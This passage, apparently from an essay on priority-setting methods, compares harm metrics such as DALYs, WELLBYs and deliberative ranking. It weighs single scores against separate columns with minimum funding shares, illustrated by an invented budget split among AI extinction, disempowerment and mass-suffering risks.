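| Dutch risk assessment | Yes, if institutions visibly suffer | Same score after six months as for ever | Counts seriously injured and ill people, but not how much they suffer | No |
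| Multi-criteria analysis | If it has a criterion | If it has a criterion | If it has a criterion | If it has a criterion |
| Deliberative ranking | If the summaries describe it | If the summaries describe it | If the summaries describe it | If the panel cares about them |
| WELLBYs | Only if people become less satisfied | Only if someone adds up future years | Down to the bottom of the scale, and only in humans | No |
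| Share of future value lost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the view of ethics |
| Indicators of human influence | Yes | Partly, through tests of reversibility | No | No |

Multi-criteria analysis and deliberative ranking are the two methods that can cover every outcome, but only because the analyst can add a column for any outcome, and the analyst still has to find information to fill it.

### One number or several columns

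The best argument for a single number is that funders have to compare outcomes anyway when they allocate a budget. A funder with $100 million has to divide it, and a table with 18 columns doesn't show how. With a single number, anyone can check whether the funder would pay $1 million to save a life in one programme but refuse to pay $100,000 to save a life in another.

A single number also makes it harder for advocates to pick whichever measure favors their cause. With enough separate measures, nearly every problem would rank first on one of them, and its advocates could cite that one. DALYs limit this because advocates for different diseases have to accept the same rules. But those rules count disempowerment as zero, so advocates of preventing it can't make their case under them, however strong their evidence is.

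Separate columns are better when people agree on the facts but disagree about the weights. If one committee member gives disempowerment a weight of 0.1 and another gives it 0.8, the average of 0.45 reflects neither member's view, and readers might take it for a measurement.

A funder who keeps the columns separate could guarantee each of them a minimum share of the money and divide the rest by expected burden. Applied to the invented AI budget, with a minimum of 15% for each of the three risks, this gives:

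| Weight for disempowerment | Minimum shares? | Extinction | Disempowerment | Mass suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| 0 | Yes | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| 1 | No | 24% | 73% | 2% |
| 1 | Yes | 28% | 55% | 16% |

With minimum shares, disempowerment's share ranges from 15% to 55% depending on which of the disputed weights are used, instead of from 0% to 73%. Minimum shares make most sense for neglected problems, where the first few projects may achieve a lot or at least show whether progress is possible.

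Minimum shares also have drawbacks. If extinction research would do far more good than anything else, 30% of the budget goes to the wrong place. Every interest group will also want its own minimum share, and seven groups with 15% each would need more than the whole budget. A funder could limit these demands by setting the list of columns before inviting applications and reviewing it every few years. If one column has no project worth funding, the funder can save its share for a later year.
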